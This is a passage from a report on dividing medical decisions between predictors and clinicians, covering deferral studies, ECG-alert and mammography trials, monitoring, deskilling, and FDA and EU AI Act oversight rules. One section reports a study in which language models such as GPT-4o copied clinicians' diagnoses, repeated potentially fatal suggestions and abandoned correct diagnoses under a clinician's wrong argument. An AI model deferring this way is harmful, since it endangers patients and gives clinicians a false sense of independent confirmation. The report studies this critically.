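The results for tuberculosis were mixed. The researchers tried CoDoC with five commercial programs on chest X-rays from Bangladesh and checked the results against Xpert. Routing some cases to radiologists raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the programs but did not help the two most accurate ones. Those two hardly improved even when the researchers tuned the routing on the test data itself, which should exaggerate its benefit. A hospital can run the same check on its own past cases before paying for radiologists' time.

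All of these tests used old records, and Google DeepMind's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* calls the work theoretical. The calculations also assume that clinicians would decide the cases routed to them as they did before, but the selective-prediction experiment described earlier gives reason to doubt this.

Newer tests have not settled how much routing helps. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without a network's predictions.

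| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| Network alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists who see the predictions | 92.3% |
| Routing between the network and an unaided radiologist | 92.0% |
| Routing with a third option, a radiologist who sees the predictions | 97.5% |

The last figure is surprisingly high, given that the third option alone was right only 92.3% of the time. A routing program given only the condition in question did just as well, so the original program had probably learned which reader was best for each condition, not which patients to pass on. The researchers also averaged the radiologists into a single reader, so the result may not hold for any individual radiologist.

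Routing can be useful when people and predictors are good at different things. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the network was better at diagnosing early scarring of the liver. Dividing the scans between them cut the number that radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%. A hospital may not need to train a separate program to route cases. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) found that ordinary measures of a network's uncertainty were a promising way to choose which cases to pass on to a person.

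### Measuring how people respond to scores

There are too many possible arrangements for a hospital to try them all and keep the best. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose measuring a single curve instead. The curve, *V*(*x*), is the share of cases that people get right after seeing a calibrated predicted probability *x*. The predictor alone would get a share max(*x*, 1 − *x*) of those cases right. The hospital should let the predictor decide wherever that share is higher than *V*(*x*), and leave the rest to people.

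They tried this on fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements after seeing the probability that GPT-4o, an AI model from 2024, gave to each being true. Participants could also search the web.

| GPT-4o's probability that the statement is true | People right after seeing it | GPT-4o right alone |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
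| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People did better than GPT-4o only when it gave a probability between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they would have been right more often if they had accepted its answer. They did worse mainly because they were overconfident in their own evidence. In the second stage, about 2,000 other people tested arrangements built from this curve.

| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
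| People who see the probability | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o on clear cases, unaided people on the rest | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o on clear cases, people who see the probability on the rest | 74.9% |

The last two results are too close to tell apart. Dividing the cases produced almost all of the benefit, and showing people the probability on their share added almost nothing. The radiology experiment described earlier led to similar advice. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), cases should go to radiologists or to the network, but rarely to a radiologist with the network's help.

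Combining people's stated probabilities with GPT-4o's would not have done much better here. The best formula was right 75.3% of the time. Combining human and AI judgments may help more in medical diagnosis. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that adding one AI model to a group of human diagnosticians substantially improved the group's accuracy, because people and AI systems made different mistakes.

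The August 2026 version of the fact-checking paper also estimates what would happen with a stronger model. Working alone, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search was right 86.4% of the time. The best division of cases between people and Sol would raise this to only 86.7%, and people would decide 13.9% of the cases, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. If people saw Sol's probabilities and decided every case themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

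*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* reaches a similar conclusion from a theoretical model. If AI systems keep improving and people do not get better at using them, letting the system decide alone eventually becomes best. When a person's information overlaps heavily with the system's, having the system assist the person is never the best option, so either the person or the system should decide alone.

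A hospital using this method should measure the average harm from errors instead of the share of correct answers, since a missed case and a false alarm are rarely equally bad. It should also check the method's main assumption, that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This can fail when people and the predictor use much the same evidence. In the fact-checking experiment, the two overlapped little (correlations of 0.13 and 0.20 after accounting for the true answer). A cardiologist's reading of a heart trace probably overlaps more with a network's score, so the hospital should test the chosen arrangement on new cases, as the second stage did.

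### Recommendations for people who will sometimes override

Under the listed-facts rule, the hospital knows that overseers will ignore the recommendation for any patient with a listed fact, so it should base the recommendation on the risk among patients without one. In the example of 10,000 people, the average flagged person has a 14% risk, but a flagged person without the listed fact has a 17% risk. If treatment is worthwhile only above 15%, an overseer who looks up the average would wrongly leave that person untreated.

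*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested this idea in a hiring game with 1,083 people. Players decided whether to hire each of 25 invented applicants. They knew which job the applicant wanted but not the applicant's personality type, while the algorithm had the type but not the job. Every engineering applicant was a good hire, compared with 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants.

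The ordinary algorithm recommended hiring a personality type if at least half of all applicants of that type were good. A second version left out the engineers, on the assumption that players would hire them whatever it recommended. It recommended against one more type than the ordinary algorithm did, which would have been a mistake if players had followed that recommendation for engineers too.

| What the player saw | Correct decisions |
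|---|---|
| No recommendation | 69.5% |
| Ordinary recommendation | 76.2% |
| Recommendation worked out without the engineers | 81.6% |

The ordinary algorithm would have been right 76% of the time alone, so involving a person clearly helped only with the second version. Players mostly overrode it for engineers, as they should have, but their accuracy was still far below the best possible 96%.

This is encouraging for the listed-facts rule, because people used a decisive private fact well when they knew exactly what it meant. But the task was about as easy as such a task can be. Players could look at a chart of all the applicants while they decided, and being an engineer settled the question, whereas a clear scan in the earlier example only reduces a flagged person's risk from 14% to 4%. The benefit was larger among players who correctly answered questions about how their algorithm worked,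 so a hospital should explain to overseers which patients a recommendation is for.

### Recording both opinions before they meet

Agreement between a doctor and a predictor is reassuring only if they reached their answers separately. Suppose each is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If the predictor just repeats the doctor's answer, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time.

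A language model that reads a patient's chart can repeat the doctor's opinion, unlike a network that reads only the voltages of a heart trace. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) found this using 61 published medical cases and 21 versions of eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model first listed possible diagnoses from the case alone. It then saw the case again with a clinician's reasoning attached and an instruction to do its own analysis.

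After the models saw a clinician's list that included the correct diagnosis, their own lists included it 20.4 percentage points more often than before. When the clinician's list left it out, the models' lists included it 5.4 points less often on average, and GPT-4o's included it 29.8 points less often. Some of the improvement probably came from copying. At least three of a model's diagnoses matched the expert clinician's in 66% of runs before the model saw the clinician's list, and in 94% afterwards.

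The models also repeated dangerous advice. Doctors rated how much harm each misleading suggestion could do. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal suggestions in at least one of 20 runs, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting repeated 11%.

Choosing a model that rarely changes its answer does not solve the problem, because such a model may also reject correct arguments. In simulations where a clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o switched away from a correct one 97% of the time. The versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering did so only 6% to 7% of the time. However, when their own diagnosis was wrong, they accepted a correct argument only about 27% of the time. Telling GPT-5 that the simulated clinician was unsure removed the harm from misleading lists of diagnoses and kept the benefit of good ones. Newer models may behave differently.

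Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's answer before entering the clinician's reasoning, at least for models that give in easily. A hospital should also ask the clinician to write down an opinion before seeing the model's answer. The hospital needs both separate opinions to build a rule for combining them or to set up routing, and to test what the overseer adds. Once either opinion has influenced the other, nobody can recover the originals from the final decision.

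### Reasons other than accuracy

A hospital may want a person to decide even if the predictor makes fewer mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues note that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation. Agarwal and colleagues note that in some fields society may prefer people to make the final decision.

One reason is that a risk estimate leaves out the patient's wishes, so someone has to ask about them. Two patients with the same 7% risk of sudden death may reasonably disagree about having a defibrillator implanted, because one fears dying suddenly and the other dreads surgery or unnecessary shocks.

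Consent also requires the doctor to talk with the patient. A doctor who cannot see the cue cannot point to what is wrong on the trace, but can explain how many people with that score later had the outcome, what a further test would show, and what might happen if the patient declines the test.

Accountability is harder to assign. A patient who is harmed should be able to find someone who can explain the decision and change how the hospital makes it. A cardiologist who signs off every score but cannot check any of them fills that role in name only, and may take the blame for errors that nobody in that position could have caught. It makes more sense to hold the people who tested the predictor and set its threshold responsible for the scores, and the cardiologist responsible for the treatment.

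These are all reasons for a person to choose the treatment, but not to estimate the risk by eye. Most of the arrangements can keep the two tasks separate. A combining rule can report a risk and leave the treatment to the doctor and patient. The listed-facts rule can do the same if it restricts only changes to the risk estimate, so that a patient can refuse treatment for a reason that isn't on the list. Routing is less suitable, because nobody discusses the confident cases with the patient unless the hospital adds that step. The predictor can reasonably act alone when the automatic step is small and easy to refuse, such as an invitation to a scan.

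Leaving every decision to people lowers accuracy, and the loss may grow as predictors improve. In the fact-checking study, it was 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the best division of decisions between people and GPT-4o, and an estimated 3.7 points less accurate than the best division with GPT-5.6 Sol.

A confirmatory test avoids much of that loss when a suitable one exists. The patient can accept or refuse it, and the doctor gets a result that people know how to interpret. In the example of 10,000 people, the doctor can make the final treatment decision with or without the test. When the doctor is free to override the predictor based on visible signs, 80 of the 200 ill people get treatment. With the test, up to 144 do, depending on how many accept it.

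## Testing and monitoring the person and the predictor together

The figure of 144 also depends on doctors ordering the confirmatory test for everyone the predictor flags. If they order it for only half, about 72 ill people get treatment, fewer than the 80 under free override, even though the predictor and the test are as accurate as before.

Validation on past records measures the predictor alone. The result for patients also depends on how often people act on the score, in which cases, and what they would have done without it. To measure the combined effect, a hospital has to compare patients who went through the new system with similar patients who did not. Random assignment is the surest way to make the two groups similar.

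### What to randomise

| What chance decides | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the output | Half of the doctors see the score | Does the score improve on what doctors do now? |
| The right to override | All doctors see the score, but only half may cancel the test that follows a flag | Do overrides help or harm? |
| The whole workflow | Half of the patients go through the new process and half through the old one | Is the new process better, whichever part of it is responsible? |

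Trials that give doctors access to a predictor's score leave them free to ignore it, so a disappointing result may mean that the predictor is poor or that hardly any doctors used it. A hospital deciding how much discretion to allow would learn most from a trial that randomises whether doctors may override the predictor, but none of the trials described here did that.

### Trials of alerts from heart traces

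*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* identified 11 prospective trials of predictors that read heart traces. One of the largest is EAGLE, which Yao, Rushlow and colleagues (2021) reported in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*. Their network screens for an ejection fraction of 50% or less, a treatable weakness of the heart. The trial randomly assigned 120 primary care teams either to see the network's results or not to see them. The 22,641 patients had no known heart failure and were having a heart trace anyway.

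*Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* explains that the network scored patients in both groups, but only the teams with access saw the results. The researchers could therefore compare flagged patients whose doctors knew about the flag with those whose doctors did not. Within 90 days, doctors with access had newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of all their patients, compared with 1.6% for doctors without access.

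In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar trial in a Taiwanese hospital, with 13,631 inpatients whose doctors were not cardiologists. They randomised patients rather than doctors, using medical record numbers. New diagnoses within 30 days rose from 1.1% to 1.5%. The table shows what happened to the flagged patients in both trials. Its last row assumes that every diagnosis came from an ultrasound during the trial.

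| Flagged patients | EAGLE, no alert | EAGLE, alert | Taiwan, no alert | Taiwan, alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had an ultrasound | 38.1% | 49.6% | 42.5% | 36.7% |
| Newly diagnosed with a low ejection fraction | 14.5% | 19.5% | 8.6% | 12.6% |
| Diagnoses per 100 ultrasounds | 38 | 39 | 20 | 34 |

In EAGLE, half of the flagged patients did not have the recommended test, even though their doctors had received an alert. Many of the others would have had the test anyway, so the alert led to an extra test for only about 12 in every 100 flagged patients. Those extra tests were worthwhile because they led to about five more diagnoses per 100 flagged patients.

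The last row also bears on whether doctors were right not to test the other patients. Without an alert, doctors used their own judgement to choose which of these patients to test, and 38% of the tests found a low ejection fraction. Of the extra tests prompted by the alert, 43% did (5.0 ÷ 11.5). So there is no sign that the doctors' judgement picked out the flagged patients most likely to have a weak heart. If the untested half had low ejection fractions at the same rate, doctors missed about as many cases as they found. But some of the untested patients may have been too ill to benefit or may have had a recent ultrasound, and only a trial that randomised the right to decline the test could settle the question.

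In Taiwan, the alert did not lead to more ultrasounds, but doctors made better choices about whom to test. They also consulted a cardiologist about 29.3% of the flagged patients, up from 23.5%. These consultations may have improved the choices, because a cardiologist who cannot see the cue can still examine the patient and read the chart. This explanation is tentative because Tsai and colleagues looked at the consultations only after noticing the odd pattern in the ultrasounds.

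Some clinicians followed the EAGLE alerts much more often than others. According to Mayo Clinic, which ran the trial and holds the patent, those who followed them most were twice as likely to diagnose a low ejection fraction as those who followed them least. The clinicians who followed them most tended to have less experience with complex patients, but age, sex and years in practice made no significant difference to how often clinicians followed the alerts. The trial did not randomize who followed the alerts, so some of the gap in diagnoses may reflect differences between the clinicians' patients.

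More diagnoses do not necessarily mean that patients live longer. In the Taiwan trial, about the same share of patients died within 30 days with alerts (4.3%) as without them (4.5%), and *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* notes that neither trial was designed to show a survival benefit.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested whether alerting physicians to high-risk patients reduces deaths. Their network estimates the risk of death from a heart trace. In the alert group, physicians received an alert if the score was above a level that only 5% of the general population, but about 10% of hospital patients, exceed. Among the 15,965 patients in the study, 3.6% of the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the control group.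 The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.99. The benefit was mainly in flagged patients, whose hazard ratio was 0.69.

This is the best evidence so far that acting on a hidden cue can save lives, though the confidence interval only just excludes no effect. It is also unclear what the physicians did differently. The trial's abstract reports that flagged patients in the alert group received more intensive care, but gives no figure for how often physicians acted on an alert. Among flagged patients, deaths from heart disease fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, a surprisingly large drop, and the lower figure probably represents only one or two people.

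### When people do not use the predictor

Later trials show how much a predictor's benefit depends on whether people act on its output. In the DULCE trial, a network searched routine heart traces from 15,596 adults for signs of liver disease, which few doctors would look for there. Boateng and Duong (2026) report in *Listening to the Heart to Identify Liver Fibrosis* that alerts to primary care teams raised new diagnoses of advanced disease within 180 days from 0.5% to 1.0% overall, and from 1.1% to 4.4% among flagged patients. They add that clinicians often did not follow the alerts, which probably made the effect smaller.

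A British trial of an AI stethoscope found no clear effect on new heart failure diagnoses. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomised 205 general practices. The 96 practices with the device had 701,933 registered patients but used it for only 12,725 examinations in a year. They diagnosed new heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the other practices, a difference that could easily be chance. Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, reports that use declined in some practices because the device added steps and did not work well with their record systems.

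The same article reports that doctors found nearly twice as many cases of heart failure in patients they examined with the device, and presents this as a sign that the device works. But these patients had symptoms of heart failure, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet*, so doctors would have found more cases among them with any stethoscope. The results of an English trial of screening for atrial fibrillation, described in *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, could be misread in the same way. Diagnoses among high-risk people rose only from 4.93% to 5.63%, a difference that could be due to chance, but reached 9.41% among those who took the test they were offered. A hospital should judge a predictor by everyone in the group that had access to it, because people who use a device or accept a test differ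 from those who don't.

### A trial of a whole workflow

The largest test of a redesigned workflow is the Swedish mammography trial MASAI, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Mammograms are usually read twice. In the new process, according to Lund University, an AI system's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the system marked suspicious findings for them.

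The trial randomised 105,934 women and mainly measured the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screenings. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women and 93. The new process was no worse by the trial's standard, but a difference of 11 is too small to show that it was better. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* notes that radiologists had 44% less reading work in earlier results.

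The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because every extra cancer found at screening counts as a success. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed before the next screening, interval cancers should have fallen by far more than 11. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been diagnosed later, and some might never have caused harm.

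The trial randomised the whole process, so it cannot show how much of the result came from the routing and how much from the marks. It is also limited evidence about hidden cues, because a radiologist can often see why a marked spot is suspicious, and sending high-risk cases to a second reader helps only if that reader has a chance of seeing something.

### Effects that change with use

A trial also measures people at one stage of getting used to the predictor. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance had dealt with this. They divide the effect of assistance into parts.

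| Doctors' situation after a year | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Have never seen the scores | 70% |
| See the scores for the first time | 78% |
| Have seen the scores all year | 75% |
| Saw the scores all year, then lost them | 67% |

The *immediate effect* is the gain when doctors first see the scores, here 8 percentage points. The *habituation effect* is the further change from a year of use, here a loss of 3 points. The *global effect* is the sum of the two, here a gain of 5 points. The *skilling effect* is the difference in performance between doctors who have just lost the scores and doctors who never had them, here a loss of 3 points.

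When the immediate effect is good and the habituation effect is bad, doctors may have begun to accept all of the predictor's outputs or to ignore them all. The numbers alone do not distinguish these two cases, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend also interviewing the doctors. When the immediate effect is bad and the habituation effect is good, doctors probably need practice before they use the predictor on real patients.

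To measure all four effects, they propose a *stepped double wedge* trial. Some doctors always see the scores, some never do, and others start or stop seeing them on staggered dates. On any given date, researchers can compare doctors who have just started, long-term users, those who have just stopped and those who never started.

Many trials instead toss a coin for each patient, so that the same doctor sees the score for some patients and not others. These trials can misjudge the effect of showing it for every patient, because doctors' responses can change with exposure. Suppose an alert for a yes-or-no decision is right 90% of the time. Whether or not it is right, doctors agree with it 10 percentage points more often when they first see it, and another 20 points more often after long use. Each extra agreement replaces a decision that is right 10% of the time with one that is right 90% of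 the time, so showing the alert for every patient would eventually raise accuracy by 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 points. In a coin-toss trial, doctors see the alert half as often. If the later rise in agreement is proportional to exposure, total agreement rises by 20 points instead of 30, and the trial finds a gain of only 16 points. If doctors instead grew tired of the alert and followed it less often, the trial would overstate its benefit.

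*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* points out that Lin and colleagues randomised individual patients under 39 physicians, so a physician could have patients in both groups. This could bias the result in either direction. For example, a physician who gets used to alerts may also take the absence of an alert as reassurance, and physicians never received alerts for control patients. That would harm the control group and make the alerts look better than they are.

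In simulations of growing reliance on an algorithm, the double wedge estimated the global effect more accurately than the coin toss only when it included enough doctors: more than about 175 if past exposure mattered a lot, and more than about 3,700 if it mattered little. A single department could still stagger its doctors' start dates, but it would have to pool its results with those of other hospitals.

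How people adapt to a hidden-cue predictor probably depends on how soon they learn whether a flag was right. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of alert fatigue, doctors lose faith in the algorithm after they see it make mistakes, which can only happen if they learn of the mistakes quickly. Doctors rarely find out quickly whether a warning about death within a year was wrong. But an ultrasound gives an answer within days, and in EAGLE about six in ten flagged patients who had one did not have a low ejection fraction. Doctors could tire of an alert like that even though it is worth following.

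### When treatment makes a correct warning look false

When people act on a predictor's warning and prevent the outcome, the correct warning looks like a mistake. In the invented hospital with 1,000 patients, 30 of the 100 flagged patients would die within a year if nobody acted. If the hospital treats all 100 and prevents two thirds of those deaths, only 10 die, and the warnings for the 20 patients it saved look like false alarms.

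| | Nobody acts on the scores | The hospital treats flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 flagged patients | 30 | 10 |
| Deaths among 900 unflagged patients | 30 | 30 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 25% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The predictor is unchanged and has helped to save 20 lives, but it looks worse by every measure in the table. A better treatment would make it look even worse. If the hospital retrained the predictor on these results, flagged patients would get a predicted risk of 10%, below the hospital's 20% threshold. The hospital would then stop treating them, and deaths would rise back to 30.

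The trial by Lin and colleagues suggests how large the distortion can be. Among flagged patients, 0.2% died of heart disease when alerts were sent, compared with 2.4% in the control group, which had no alerts. A hospital that recorded outcomes only after alerts would have seen just the lower rate and might have dismissed the warning.

There are several ways around the problem, though each has a cost:

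- *Keep a group whose scores nobody sees.* This gives the clearest answer, and both ejection-fraction trials did it. It is hard to justify once a trial has shown that acting on the score saves lives, but a hospital that is introducing a predictor one ward at a time can use the wards still waiting.
- *Check something that treatment has not had time to change.* An ultrasound soon after the flag shows whether the heart was weak at the time. A forecast of death has no such test.
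- *Check calibration below the threshold.* Patients at 1% and 8% received no extra treatment, so their death rates still test those scores. This does not test the scores that matter most.
- *Compare patients just above the threshold with those just below it.* Their risks are almost the same but their treatment differs, so a sudden drop in deaths at the threshold is a sign that treatment works. Few patients are that close to the line.
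- *Adjust for who received treatment.* This works only if the records contain everything that influenced the doctor's choice.

Treatment can hide the value of a good override in the same way.

### A monitoring plan

Trials end, but equipment, patients and habits keep changing, so the hospital has to go on checking.

Monitoring should begin with a log of each case that records the score, the version of the predictor and the machine that made the recording. The log should also include the overseer's own estimate, made before the score appears, the decision, and the reason for any override. Alerts that nobody opened should be logged separately from overrides. EAGLE used follow-up emails to collect reasons. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, clinicians who received an alert got an email if they neither ordered an ultrasound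 nor explained why not.

Next, the hospital follows up a random sample of unflagged patients to find out what the predictor misses. In EAGLE, about four in ten new diagnoses were in patients the network had not flagged, and those were only the cases that doctors happened to find. The sample has to be fairly large. If the hospital gives ultrasounds to 300 of 9,400 unflagged patients and finds three weak hearts, the best estimate is 94 missed cases, but the true number could be from about 20 to 270. With 1,000 ultrasounds and ten weak hearts, the range narrows to about 45 to 170.

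The hospital then compares predicted with observed outcomes for each site, type of machine and group of patients, using outcomes that treatment has not changed. Small groups take longer to assess because chance affects their results more. If the predictor forecasts 30 deaths, chance alone will usually produce between 20 and 41, and if it forecasts five, between one and ten. Among 20 groups, one or two will probably look wrong by chance, so the hospital should first recheck a surprising result on new patients. It should start a new count when equipment or software changes, since averaging over both periods could hide a sudden failure.

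Overrides should be scored separately for each type of reason. When a doctor cancels a flag, the patient often isn't tested, so the hospital should offer a test to a random sample of these patients. In the example below, an ultrasound is worthwhile if the chance of a low ejection fraction is above 10%.

| Reason for cancelling the flag | Patients tested anyway | Low ejection fraction | Plausible range for the true rate | Result |
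|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trace looks normal | 100 | 38 | 29% to 48% | Doctors may no longer cancel for this reason |
| A recent ultrasound was normal | 100 | 3 | 1% to 9% | Doctors may cancel without review |
| General impression of the patient | 40 | 5 | 4% to 27% | Keep testing a sample |

One of the doctors' reasons for cancelling flags is sound, but combining all the reasons hides this. Of the 240 patients, 46 (19%) had a low ejection fraction, which by itself would suggest that doctors should stop cancelling flags altogether. The table leaves out reasons that are not forecasts, such as a patient's refusal or a lack of appointments.

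The last column follows a rule that the hospital should write down before it sees any results, because otherwise people can always justify keeping the arrangement they prefer. Doctors may no longer use a reason if the whole plausible range is above 10%, and may use it freely if the whole range is below 10%. The hospital can use the same approach to widen doctors' powers, for example by letting them order tests for patients the predictor has cleared. The rule should also set the review dates, because someone who checks every week and acts on the first striking result will often be acting on chance.

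### Loss of skill

Overseers may also get worse at their own part of the work. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The study covered four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for finding polyps. It compared how well doctors did in colonoscopies without the system before and after they had begun to use it regularly.

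The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before and 22.4% afterwards. The confidence interval for the drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The drop remained after the researchers accounted for patients' age and sex.

The study compared two periods, so other changes between them, such as in the doctors' workload, could have contributed to the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. A comparison with doctors who never had the system, which Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect measures, would have been more convincing. The study also covered only about half a year, too short to show whether the decline lasts. Other evidence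 suggests the opposite. An editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study's results a reassuring signal.

Polyps are visible, so a doctor who stops looking carefully can lose the ability to find them. Cardiologists could never see the predictor's cues, so the skills they risk losing are the ones that justify having an overseer: recognising a heart attack the predictor has missed, noticing a misplaced electrode, and learning from the patient something the trace does not contain. They also need to practise estimating risk unaided, because the hospital's tests of its overseers rely on those estimates.

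The hospital can use the log to test these skills too. If overseers always record their own reading before the score appears, the hospital can check each year whether they still catch the visible problems. It could also withhold the score for a small random share of low-risk cases, to see whether overseers look less carefully when they expect the predictor to help.

Practice will not prepare anyone to assess patients whose traces look normal when the predictor breaks down. The hospital can store those patients' recordings and score them once the predictor is running again. For patients who cannot wait, the hospital needs a simpler risk formula based on the chart.

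## What the law asks of the overseer

American and European laws on medical software and its users limit how hospitals can divide decisions between a predictor and a person. Several of their conditions require that a person be able to review, interpret or override the software's output. Someone who cannot see the predictor's cue can fully meet some of these conditions, but can meet others only if they are interpreted generously.

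### The American test for decision-support software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including many programs that help doctors make decisions. In 2016 Congress exempted some of these programs in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency last revised on January 29, sets out the four criteria that a program must meet to escape regulation:

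- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It gives a health professional recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

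A predictor that analyses heart traces, retinal photographs or X-rays fails the first criterion, so it is a device however well its maker explains it and whether or not doctors can see the cue. The FDA applies this criterion strictly and counts even five successive intervals between heartbeats as a pattern. The fourth criterion is a condition for exemption from regulation, so doctors don't break this law by using a regulated device when they can't review the basis for its scores.

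The fourth criterion matters more for predictors that use only the chart. Suppose a program predicts death from a combination of a dozen blood results that no doctor would recognise. To let a doctor review the basis of the program's recommendations, the FDA suggests describing the inputs, the patients in the training data and the results of testing. A doctor can review all of this without perceiving the cue. But the FDA also wants the doctor to understand how the program's logic applied to the particular patient, which may be impossible.

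One of the FDA's examples is a program that reads patients' records, including mammography reports, and suggests follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. It fails the fourth criterion because doctors cannot find out exactly which inputs it uses, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. A better label could fix the first two problems. Listing the variables would technically fix the third, but a doctor still could not combine hundreds of weak signs unaided.

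Another example suggests that software tends to be regulated when it uses unfamiliar cues. The FDA does not intend to regulate a program that predicts heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a standard blood test, but it does intend to do so if the program also uses genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation.

A hospital might also write a second program that combines a regulated predictor's score with facts from the patient's chart. The FDA generally treats a device's result as ordinary medical information if the hospital uses the device as its label directs, so the second program could be exempt. Doctors could check how the program combined the score with the other facts, but they could not check the score itself.

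### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, apply to "high-risk" systems. These include many AI-based medical devices, as well as systems for sensitive uses such as criminal proceedings. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the rule on human oversight. Under this rule, the provider, usually the company that built the system, must supply it in a way that enables overseers to do five things.

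| What the overseer must be able to do | Can someone who cannot see the cue do it? |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Mostly, using test results and outcomes from many patients |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Yes, but awareness does not show which scores are wrong |
| Correctly interpret the output | Yes, if this means knowing what a 30% risk means; no, if it means knowing why this patient scored 30% |
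| Decide not to use the system, or override it, in any particular situation | Yes, though perhaps without good grounds |
| Stop the system | Yes |

The third row is the most doubtful. If a court required overseers to explain individual scores, nobody could lawfully supply a high-risk predictor whose cue was completely hidden. The weaker reading seems more likely, because Article 14 requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate" and says interpretation should take account of the tools and methods available.

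The overseer is also not meant to be the only safeguard. Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these requirements, which include accuracy, data governance, record keeping and risk management. A provider therefore cannot make up for an inaccurate predictor by telling doctors to watch it carefully.

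For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. If the match depended on a cue people cannot see, two people looking at the same images would be no better at checking it than one. They would need other evidence, such as an identity document.

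### Automation bias as a legal concept

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. They point out that the Act explicitly requires the provider to make overseers aware of it, although the hospital or other organisation that uses the system controls many of its causes, such as workload and training. Article 26 requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this should include making overseers aware of automation bias, and that a warning in the manual is not enough because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

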